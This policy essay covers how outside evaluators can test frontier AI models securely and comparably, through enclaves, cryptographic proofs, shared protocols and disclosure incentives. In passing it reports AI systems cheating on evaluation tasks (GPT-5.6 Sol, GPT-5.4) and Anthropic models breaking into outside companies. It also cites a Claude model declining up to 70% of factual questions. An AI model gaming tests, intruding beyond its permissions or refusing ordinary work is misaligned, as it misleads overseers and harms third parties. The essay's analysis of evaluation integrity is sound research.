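An evaluator could avoid both problems by running the model on its own computers, as anyone can with an open-weight model. This is rare for closed models. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a test. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists the dangers that developers see in deeper access, including theft of the model, tampering and stolen login details. Google supported the project, but the dangers are real, and some evaluators would struggle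 to protect such valuable weights.

The remaining option is to run the tests in a neutral environment. A trusted organisation could host it, but both sides would have to trust that organisation with their secrets. Three techniques from cryptography and computer security can replace some of that trust with evidence.

### Committing to a test in advance

A cryptographic commitment lets an evaluator keep test items secret and later prove that they haven't changed. For each item, the evaluator combines the question and answer with a long random number and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It publishes the hashes before the test begins. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the question, and the random number stops people from guessing a question and checking whether its hash matches. If the evaluator later reveals an item and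 its random number, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

The commitment proves that the evaluator fixed its questions and answers by a certain date, so it can't, for example, swap in harder questions after seeing a rival's score. It doesn't prove that the questions are good or that they haven't leaked.

Rajore and colleagues describe a way to check the quality of a private test without revealing every item. After the evaluator has published its commitments, an auditor picks some items at random, and the evaluator must reveal them. If at least 5% of a large test is faulty, the chance that 100 randomly chosen items are all sound is at most 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. An auditor who finds no faults in the 100 can therefore be fairly confident that more than 95% of the test is sound.

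An audit of FrontierMath would have needed a much smaller sample. With errors in 42% of problems, the chance that ten random problems are all sound is about 0.58^10, or 0.4%, so checking ten would almost certainly have revealed an error if the auditor could recognise one. Checking them would have been the slow part, since each problem could take a specialist hours or days.

Hashing the items takes almost no compute, but each item the auditor opens becomes a little less secret. Opening 100 items from a 400-item test exposes a quarter of it. The evaluator must also show that it used the same items in the real test, because a dishonest evaluator could commit to a good test for the auditor and run a bad one on the model. Rajore and colleagues point out that a secure enclave can check this by comparing the questions it receives with the published commitment.

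### Running the test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a sealed environment inside a computer. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe how a developer and an evaluator can use one for a "double-blind" test, in which neither sees the other's secrets:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its questions and the code that marks the answers. Either can give the other a mock version to practise on.
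2. One of them rents the enclave from a cloud company and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other privileges.
3. The enclave's chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads and signs the list with a secret key that comes from the manufacturer. The signed list is called an attestation.
4. Both parties check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they expect. Most of that software is open source and produces the same hashes whenever anyone builds it, so they can work out the right values themselves. Each also supplies a fresh random number for the attestation to include, which rules out an old report.
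5. Both encrypt their secrets and send them to the enclave, where code runs only if both have approved it.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down. The key to its memory disappears with it.

In the fifth step, each side may have to approve code that it can't fully read, because the code itself may contain trade secrets. The owner can hide parts of the code, and the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list would include adding two arrays of numbers, for example, but not sending data over the internet.

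The attestation proves that a genuine chip ran the expected software, but users must still trust the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for the keys and wrote the lowest layer of software, parts of which nobody else can inspect. The design also assumes that the manufacturer and the cloud company won't collude. Researchers have broken enclaves before. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that worked by observing side effects of the computation, sending malicious interrupts and misleading the processor about where data was in memory. Because the attestation identifies the software version, users can refuse to send secrets to a version with a known flaw, but this doesn't protect them against unreported flaws.

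### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the first of two notable pilots in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own, and five rows from a biology dataset in place of a secret test. The whole process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, but moving the data, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest of the time working out and approving what the enclave would do, and some asked for something as simple as the padlock that a web browser shows for a secure site.

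That pilot couldn't show whether a company would trust an enclave with a valuable model, because neither asset in it was secret. Google DeepMind announced a pilot in August 2026 that could show this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of one of Google's proprietary Gemini Flash-Lite models. AVERI, the research institute of Miles Brundage, who led the paper on frontier AI auditing, tested the model with unreleased prompts from the industry body MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts to look for content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

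The pilot's main achievement was getting Google's lawyers and security staff to agree to put a commercial model into the enclave. It was less impressive as a test of the technology, partly because the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was small and no longer new. The model also ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to rely on the chip makers not to help Google, rather than on an unconnected developer and cloud company not to help each other. A future pilot could avoid this by using another company's cloud.

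Larger models need many chips working together, and the 2024 pilot's report warned that the timing of messages between those chips could leak information about the model. It called for research on this before anyone used large clusters of enclaves.

Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind tests to be most useful for highly sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity, and for government bodies. A government testing a model for weapons knowledge may be unable to show its questions to a company. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use protected data, and plans to use the results to inform voluntary standards. Hospitals could benefit too. Trask and colleagues mention an MLCommons system that tests medical AI on patient data without the data leaving the institution that holds it.

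### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. It can show that a model with particular weights got a certain score while keeping those weights secret. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) uses a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.

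The developer translates the model's calculations into a long list of mathematical constraints and publishes a hash of the weights. It then runs the model on each question and generates a proof that the answer came from running a model whose weights match that hash on that question. A final proof can combine these proofs into a verified score without revealing the individual answers. The developer can't fake the result by inventing answers, and nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer.

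In the version that South and colleagues tested, the questions were public, so a developer could train a model on them and then truthfully prove that it scored 98%. The questions could instead be kept secret, with only a hash of the test published, but then readers would learn only that a model did well on a test they knew nothing about. Someone would still have to vouch for the test, perhaps by opening a random sample as described above.

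The larger obstacle is the amount of computing that proofs require. The biggest language model in the experiments, a version of nanoGPT, had about 250,000 parameters. Proving a single token of its output took about 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key file, though checking the proof took under three seconds. Proving the answers to a 400-question test one at a time would take almost 13 days, even if each answer were a single token, but a developer could spread the work over many computers. Models with billions of parameters are tens of thousands of times larger, and the computing required grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations. These are 2024 figures for a system meant to handle any kind of model, and more specialised systems may be much faster.

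### What each method costs

Another cryptographic method, secure multi-party computation, has more overhead than enclaves but less than zero-knowledge proofs. The developer's and evaluator's computers exchange scrambled numbers and jointly compute the model's answers, without either side seeing the other's data. It needs no special chip, but both sides must know the model's architecture, and the fastest versions assume that both follow the protocol.

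| Method | Language model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on a GPU, Rajore and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | About 1% more time per question |
| Enclave on a CPU, Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times the price of ordinary GPU use |
| Multi-party computation, Rajore and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | About 230 times as long, with 39 gigabytes of traffic per question |
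| Zero-knowledge proof, South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token |

The two enclaves differ mainly because only one has a GPU, the chip that normally runs large models. Schnabl and colleagues used an Amazon enclave without a GPU, which produced fewer than two tokens a second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU. Their headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is lower, but it compares an ordinary CPU with the GPU and leaves out the extra cost of the enclave. Trask and colleagues put the overhead of their double-blind system below 5%, a figure they take from an earlier account of NVIDIA's chips.

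Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed version got 51.4% right on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. Their system can prove that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but a hospital that uses the full version would be relying on the score of a noticeably weaker model.

For the language models in the table, a GPU enclave is the only method that costs little more than an ordinary test. The mathematical methods are more secure, but at these prices an evaluator could afford them only for a small model or a handful of answers.

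### The right model and a good test

All these methods can tie a score to a particular set of weights, but none can show from the test alone that customers get the same weights. A developer could submit a cautious version to the enclave and sell a less cautious one.

Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by also running the product in an enclave. That enclave checks the model's hash against the one in the published test result before answering customers, and each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the score. This would also catch an honest mistake, such as releasing the wrong version. But the developer would have to serve its customers from enclaves, a much bigger commitment than using one for a test.

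With zero-knowledge proofs, customers could instead spot-check the provider by occasionally demanding proof that an answer came from the tested model. If a provider used a cheaper model for 10% of the bank's loan applications, 30 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching it (1 − 0.9^30).

However, matching weights don't guarantee that the product is the same. Checking a hash of the weights would have revealed none of the changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two not yet feasible.

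A secure run can also make a poor test harder to recognise. The enclave in *Attestable Audits* releases only a single combined result to protect both sides' secrets. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in the records of individual attempts, and a single certified score would have hidden it. Letting the evaluator read the answers would help, but developers may object because a competitor could use a large set of answers to train a copy of the model.

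### How repeated use gives a test away

A developer can overfit to a test without seeing the questions, because each score gives it a little information about which version of its model suits that test. If it keeps only the changes that raise the score, it gradually adapts the model to those questions.

If the developer knows the questions but not the answers, exact scores can reveal much more. Suppose it submits a full set of answers to a 400-item true-or-false test, then changes one answer and submits again. The change in score shows whether the new answer is right. By repeating this for each question, it could work out the entire answer key in about 400 further submissions. Reporting rounded scores would make this much harder.

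Reporting only the best of several scores can inflate the result even if nobody learns anything about individual questions. Suppose a developer has 20 variants of a model, all of which would get 50% of questions right in the long run. On a 400-item test, each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. If the variants' errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or about 4.7 points, above the true value. The developer can therefore expect to report a score of nearly 55% for a model whose true score is 50%.

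A single variant has about a 6% chance of scoring 54% or more, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 71%. Real variants of one model tend to fail the same questions, which reduces the effect. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the expected gain falls by half, to about 2.3 points.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. As Trask and colleagues summarise it, one leading company tested 27 private variants and published the top scorer. This gave the company more chances to get a high score by luck than a competitor that submitted one model.

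The arena's operators replied that the advantage was small and would shrink as users cast new votes after a model's release. They have a point, because new votes don't favour the variant that was lucky earlier. Choosing the best of 27 variants is also a sensible way to develop a product, and the winner may really be better than the others. The score is misleading only to the extent that it includes the votes the company used to choose the winner. But a model gets the most attention in its first days, when few new votes have arrived.

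### Fresh questions, limits and full records

The most reliable remedy is to choose the model on one set of questions and report its score on another. In the example, the winning variant would score about 50% on 400 new questions, which is its true accuracy. But writing new questions for a test like FrontierMath takes expert mathematicians many hours, and the new questions may also contain new errors or be easier than the old ones. An evaluator that can't get more questions could split the existing 400 in half, but the reported score would then have a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 2.5.

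Limiting submissions is cheaper, but it only partly reduces the advantage of testing many variants. Cutting the number of variants from 20 to five lowers the expected gain from choosing the best one from 4.7 points to 2.9, and even two submissions leave a gain of 1.4. Limits are more effective at stopping a developer from working out the answer key, which takes hundreds of attempts. They don't work if the developer can submit more models under other names.

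A rule that every run must be published doesn't remove the inflated score, but readers who see all 20 scores clustered around 50% won't take 54.7% at face value. Companies may object that this reveals how many unreleased models they have and how good they are, though they could use code names or publish after a delay. The evaluator also needs to know that the record is complete. *Attestable Audits* sends every result to a public log, which would make a bad score hard to hide. The log would also have to record each run as it starts, or a developer could hide a run by abandoning it before the result was published.

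When a test influences whether a company releases a model, the evaluator should pay for fresh questions, because even with a record of every run, readers can't work out exactly how much to subtract from the best score. Publishing every run is a reasonable second choice for routine comparisons, where new questions every month would cost too much.

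## What a shared evaluation protocol would have to settle

Fresh questions and complete records make an evaluator's result easier to believe, but it still may not be comparable with another evaluator's. The two may have given the model different tools, allowed it different amounts of time or disagreed about what counts as cheating. A shared protocol would settle these choices before anyone runs the test.

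### Sharing the questions or the procedure

Evaluators could share the test questions, or only the procedure for asking and marking them. School exam boards share only the procedure. They publish the syllabus, time limit and marking rules months ahead, and keep the paper sealed until the day of the exam. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a series of reasoning tests, does much the same for AI. It publishes its testing policy, its software and some practice tasks, but keeps the tasks that decide a model's official score off the web. It has to send these tasks to AI companies' servers, so it calls them "semi-private", requires the companies not to retain them, and releases a new version of the test roughly once a year.

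An industry norm needs a shared procedure more than shared questions. If every evaluator and developer had the same questions, those questions might well end up in the next models' training data. Many of them would also have no use for the questions, since a biosecurity evaluator doesn't need to test models on a bank's loan applications. But the evaluator and the bank both need to report which version of the model they tested, which tools it had and how many attempts it made.

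Even with a shared procedure, models can be ranked fairly only if one organisation keeps a set of questions hidden and gives that same set to every model, because one set may be harder than another. With ARC Prize's own software, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark but 7.8% on the semi-private ones, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

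### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published results for it on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it loses marks if it takes more actions than a typical person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

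The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness adds memory features the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so it can build on earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (approximate cost) | Provider Adapter harness (approximate cost) |
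|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,100) | 98.6% ($17,300) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,700) | 99.9% ($18,800) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,200) | 98.0% ($21,300) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,800) | 96.7% ($23,500) |

The two best scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, but nearly all of the gap between them comes from the harness, since Astra scored 98.6% with the adapter at maximum effort. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% may be chance.

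Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions as other companies' models and 99.9% with the memory features its developer built for it. Any programmer can switch these features on through OpenAI's API, so a customer who plans to use them should care more about the second figure. Someone who wants to know how much Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol needs the first, because Sol's 7.8% also came from the standard harness. That comparison shows an eightfold increase. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, including TNW in its launch coverage, as it acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

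OpenAI had objected to the standard harness in July. It found that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped older moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends that people comparing models use these settings because they best match how its products work. That makes sense for judging how useful Sol is, but OpenAI is recommending settings that suit its own models.

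Other models can also score higher with a different harness. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, against 30.16% with the standard one. The figure is the vendor's own and probably comes from the public games, because ARC Prize restricts access to the rest. If it is roughly right, Astra's twofold lead over Opus 5 on the standard harness almost disappears when each model uses a harness that suits it.

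### What the protocol must fix

The harness is only one of the choices that can change a result or how readers interpret it. A protocol would need to cover at least these eight:

| Choice | What the protocol must settle |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and reasoning setting, and whether customers can use them |
| Access | Which safeguards were on, and how much of the model's reasoning and workings the evaluator could see |
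| Elicitation effort | The budget of time, money and attempts, and whether the model was still improving when it ran out |
| Harness | The model's tools, memory and instructions, and which decisions the software makes for it |
| Cheating | How evaluators look for it and how they score it |
| Number of runs | How many times the model tries each task, and how evaluators combine the results |
| Reporting fields | The details another evaluator would need to repeat the test |
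| Publication rights | Who can publish, how soon, and what the developer can remove |

A shared protocol would have to specify which version of a model is tested, including its reasoning level, because companies can get this wrong. According to TNW, OpenAI changed five figures in Astra's launch post after publishing it. One was GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. The new figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell.

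Evaluators first need to agree on terms for describing access. Charnock and colleagues classify the ability to read a model's activations as white-box access, while Hurel and colleagues classify a limited view of them as grey-box. A report that mentions only "grey-box access" could therefore mean two quite different kinds of access. Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to adopt a single set of terms and access tiers, which would be an easy first step.

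Elicitation effort matters because many models do better with a bigger budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI hacking test in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so the score was a lower bound on the model's ability. Budgets also need a rule for exceptions. ARC Prize's policy in November capped each run at $10,000, yet every published Astra run cost more than $17,000. There may have been a good reason, but an evaluator that can waive its cap for one model can give that model an advantage.

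Harnesses also differ in how much of the work they do. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes three levels. At one extreme, the harness makes every important decision and the model fills in blanks, so strong and weak models get the same score. At the other, the model does everything, including copying the final records, so a low score may reflect bad judgement or copying errors. In between, the harness handles the mechanical work and leaves the model one decision, such as whether to retry after an error.

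Any protocol for AI agents would have to specify how to treat cheating. This choice greatly changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also affected the estimate for GPT-5.4. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from cheating.

The number of times a model attempts each question can affect its score as well as the score's precision. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* notes that OpenAI used to give its models 64 attempts at each question in AIME, a mathematics competition, and score the most common answer, but used eight attempts for a later model. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. Its most common answer will be right about 71% of the time with eight attempts, if a coin toss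 settles ties, and about 95% of the time with 64.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the results, the report lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Some of these differences must come from undisclosed settings, though the figures don't show how many.

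Common reporting fields would also let software compare results automatically. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a shared format for results, because the main testing programs store theirs in incompatible ways. It accepts incomplete records, which makes contributing easier but leaves gaps in the data. A protocol for safety decisions should be stricter, since a missing detail may explain a surprising score.

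### Who has written the candidates?

No single document settles all eight choices, but several organisations have written parts of a protocol. The Frontier Model Forum, the large AI developers' industry body, published *Third-Party Assessments* in August 2025, and OpenAI published its playbook in May 2026. On the evaluators' side, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose launch event featured speakers from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, has a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has also published its own, stricter principles.

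Governments work together through NAAIMES, a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), builds on draft guidance from CAISI, part of NIST. MLCommons, the industry body that supplied prompts for Google's double-blind pilot, has gone beyond guidance by setting the prompts, categories of harm and marking for its AILuminate benchmark.

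| Candidate | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Describes how outsiders can check a developer's tests, run different ones or add expertise | Everything binding, as it only describes members' practices |
| OpenAI's playbook | A harness that suits the claim; a stated budget; checks for cheating, refusals, leaked questions and broken tasks | Publication rights; tests for misaligned behaviour |
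| AEF-1 | Enough access, disclosed conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, open methods, limited redaction | The choice of tests and harness |
| SecureBio's principles | AEF-1, plus hidden tasks, its own public reports and published corrections | Other evaluators' practice |
| NAAIMES | A stated purpose, identical marking for every model, a record of each change to the test | AI agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, interpretation of results |
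| AILuminate | The same hazard prompts and marking for every chatbot | Most dangerous capabilities and work by agents |

The playbook is the most useful of these on harnesses. OpenAI recommends using the strongest realistic set-up to show what a model can do and the strongest realistic attack to test safeguards. To compare models, evaluators should keep the tasks, marking and budget the same and use either one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance. The popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% breaks the rule for comparisons.

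The government institutes in NAAIMES similarly want evaluators to mark every model's answers in the same way, but allow different prompts when the aim is to find out the best a model can do. Since a company and a group of governments agree on this, a shared protocol could probably adopt it with little opposition.

OpenAI suggests its own Codex as a shared harness for comparing companies' models, a choice that reflects its commercial interest. OpenAI's models may have an advantage in Codex because the company already deploys them there. Asking evaluators to try OpenAI's own models in Codex is more reasonable, because customers are likely to use them that way.

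The evaluators' documents are strongest on publication. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information, but developers have no right to hide a poor result. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions. These principles cover assessments of models, so they may not apply to SecureBio's review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic must approve that review before it is published. A common protocol should cover both kinds of work, or a company could avoid the stricter rules by calling an assessment a review.

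Official standards will probably stay general for some time. NIST has outlined a high-level standard for testing AI that would avoid prescribing methods, because the methods are changing quickly. Early in 2026, NIST also sought public comment on CAISI's more detailed practices for benchmark tests. The network's institutes plan to address AI agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They need to, because a protocol that leaves out agents would not cover the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol or Astra described above.

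### Testing once, and testing each other

In February 2025, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, announced a partnership with the US AI Safety Institute. The two would develop tests together, possibly including tests of mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer of any size could then have Scale test its model once and, if it wished, share the results with safety institutes around the world. Governments would not have to pay to build their own testing facilities.

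Scale promised details within weeks, but it is unclear whether any developer used the scheme. That June, the US government turned the institute into CAISI, as Abdu and Jacobs recount in a law review article. Meta bought nearly half of Scale the same month, which gave rival developers a new reason not to hand Scale an unreleased model. The network's 2026 guide explains how to run a test but has no section on institutes accepting each other's results. Without such an agreement, a developer may have to test the same model again in another country.

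In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models through an API, with some safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings in August. Brundage and colleagues count the exercise among the field's recent positive developments.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models followed their system instructions well but were easier to jailbreak than o3. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

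Which company did better on accuracy depends on how the evaluator marks a refusal. Claude looks safer if only wrong answers count against a model, but OpenAI's models look better if only right answers count in a model's favour. For a hospital, a refusal is usually much less harmful than a wrong drug dose, but a model that refuses most questions isn't much use. The companies had no common marking scheme, and each knew its own models far better than the other's, so the exercise was better at finding problems than at ranking models.

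Rivals have the expertise to test each other and some incentive to find faults. They also have a reason to be lenient, because each knows the other is writing a report about it. It is unclear whether the two companies have repeated the exercise, but the programmes they announced in autumn 2026 rely on separate organisations.

### What a common protocol would gain and lose

A shared protocol would mainly make models easier to compare. A hospital choosing between two models would know that a difference in their scores came from the models rather than from how they were tested. Comparison also matters for safety decisions, because METR and others often judge a new model by whether it is much more capable than earlier ones.

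A common protocol could also save a lot of money. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with both harnesses, and the 12 runs cost about $359,000 at published prices. Few evaluators could afford to repeat those runs, but most wouldn't need to if they all trusted the procedure. Small evaluators also wouldn't have to design a method from scratch. The research reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* finds that auditors lack shared standards and tools.

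Smaller developers could gain the most, because a good result on a recognised test would help them compete with famous companies, but only if they can get tested. To qualify for ARC Prize's verified leaderboard, a commercial API must bring in more than $10 million a month. The rule is meant to favour models that have to work for many real customers, but it excludes the start-ups that most need an independent score. A protocol for the whole industry would have to include them, perhaps through a cheaper published version of the test.

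The first danger is that developers would tune their models and harnesses to the protocol, since a company gains more from a higher score when everyone uses the same test. Reuel and her Stanford colleague Mike Hardy, quoted by TNW, use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves.

Shared blind spots are a more serious problem for safety. Suppose three evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous behaviour. If their methods are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If they all follow the same procedure and miss the same things, the chance is still 30%, and the hospital sees three clean reports that together are no stronger evidence than one. Real evaluators fall somewhere between these extremes, but a protocol that dictated every step would push them towards missing the same things.

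The largest companies could also write the rules to suit themselves. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to add separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models and cited its own reports as a record of the practices to include. Its members know more about testing these models than almost anyone else, but the practices they find affordable and comfortable could become the definition of adequate testing. Abdu and Jacobs warn that policymakers already treat evaluations as standards, even though standards normally come from deliberation and consensus.

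### A small common core

A compromise would be to run a short fixed test on every model and let each evaluator choose the other tests. The hospital could then compare models on the fixed test, and evaluators would use their own tests to look for problems it misses.

ARC Prize's two harnesses are a small version of this idea, with the standard harness as the core. Careful readers could see both scores and what each meant, but people still compared scores across harnesses, even though ARC Prize had labelled them clearly. The protocol would therefore need a rule that companies may compare a core score in their publicity only with other core scores.

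*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that letting companies choose and disclose their own harness may not stop them from picking the one that makes their model look best, but that locking the harness slows the development of better ones. The protocol's shared core of tests can use a locked harness without slowing that development much, because evaluators can still use newer harnesses in their own tests.

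Independent tests would also help reveal optimisation for the core, much as FrontierMath's withheld problems can reveal contamination. A new model that gained 20 points on the core but only two on an evaluator's private tasks would look suspicious. The evaluator would need to have run the same private tasks on the previous model, so even independent tests need some consistency from year to year. SecureBio already makes a similar check by comparing scores on tasks it keeps entirely to itself with scores on its other tasks.

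The core has to be short enough to leave evaluators time for their own questions. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, so a core that took eight would have left only two for anything else. A short core also limits how much the largest companies gain by influencing its contents. Finally, it takes less work to rerun on older models whenever the tasks change, as METR did when it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, to keep old and new scores comparable.

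Letting evaluators add their own tasks to a shared core reduces blind spots less than it seems to. Three evaluators who run all their tasks in the core's harness will still miss whatever that harness prevents a model from doing. At least some of the independent work should use a different harness and a different way of reading transcripts.

For now, the core of a shared protocol should cover only what models can do and how well their safeguards hold. OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, and the NAAIMES guide excludes tests of how models tend to behave. Standardising such tests too early could do harm, because models would recognise a well-known honesty test more easily. Evaluators should keep varying these tests, even though this makes results harder to compare.

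## What would make companies adopt a shared protocol

A shared protocol lets buyers compare a developer with its rivals, which a developer will welcome only if it expects to do well. Economists have argued that such developers are enough to get the practice started. In the process they call unravelling, the safest companies publish their results, buyers grow suspicious of those that stay silent, and the others follow one by one.

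Suppose five companies have safety quality scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and buyers pay each company an amount equal to the score they believe it has. Each company knows its own score and can prove it through an outside evaluation. If a company doesn't prove its score, buyers assume it has the average score of all the companies that don't.

If disclosure is free and all five companies start out silent, buyers value each of them at 3. Companies 4 and 5 can do better by publishing, so they do. The remaining three have an average of 2, so company 3 publishes too. Companies 1 and 2 now have an average of 1.5, so company 2 publishes. Company 1 gains nothing by publishing, but buyers can now work out from its silence that it is the worst.

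Now suppose disclosure costs 1, whether in fees, staff time or exposed secrets.

| Companies still silent | What buyers pay a silent company | What the best of them would keep after publishing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 5 − 1 = 4 | Company 5 publishes |
| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Company 4 publishes |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | Company 3 gains nothing and stays silent |

Company 3 would only break even by publishing, and would lose money if publishing cost any more. Buyers therefore pay 2 for each of the three companies that don't publish, which is too much for the worst and too little for company 3. A hospital that buys from one of them can't tell whether it paid too much or too little.

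Whether a company publishes also depends on what buyers expect. At a cost of 2.1, company 5 would keep 2.9 if it published, less than the 3 it gets if everyone is silent, so nobody goes first. But if buyers already expected it to publish, they would value a silent company at only 2.5, and publishing would be worthwhile. A temporary push could therefore lead to publishing that continues after the push ends.

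### Where AI markets differ from the model

The model works only if buyers notice when a company publishes nothing and draw the right conclusion. If they instead assign a value of 3 to every such company, whatever its rivals have published, companies 1, 2 and 3 publish nothing even when disclosure is free. A hospital manager who has never heard of METR is probably closer to this second kind of buyer.

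The tests must also be accurate. Suppose company 5 always gets top marks, but each of the other four has a one-in-five chance of getting them by mistake. Buyers who know this will value a company with top marks at about 3.9. If publishing costs 1, company 5 keeps about 2.9, so it does better by staying silent with the others.

Buyers must also be able to compare results. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that outsiders have no independent way to tell a company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one, or to know whether companies assess risks consistently. They have a stake in this claim because they are campaigning for a law on independent verification, but GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test support it. The lack of comparable results makes adoption harder to start, because market pressure depends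 on them and companies have little reason to produce them without that pressure.

Companies may not know their own quality. Freedman and Hadfield recount that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its records, found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, and told the public. This partly supports the theory, since one company's disclosure led to another's. But Anthropic had nothing to disclose until it checked its records, and a company that never checks can stay silent without hiding anything.

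### The White House Accord

The Accord could provide the temporary push. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the one-page Accord commits each company to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

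None of this is legally binding, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described the Accord as voluntary on 4 December. The Accord also lets each company choose its auditor and tests. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method.

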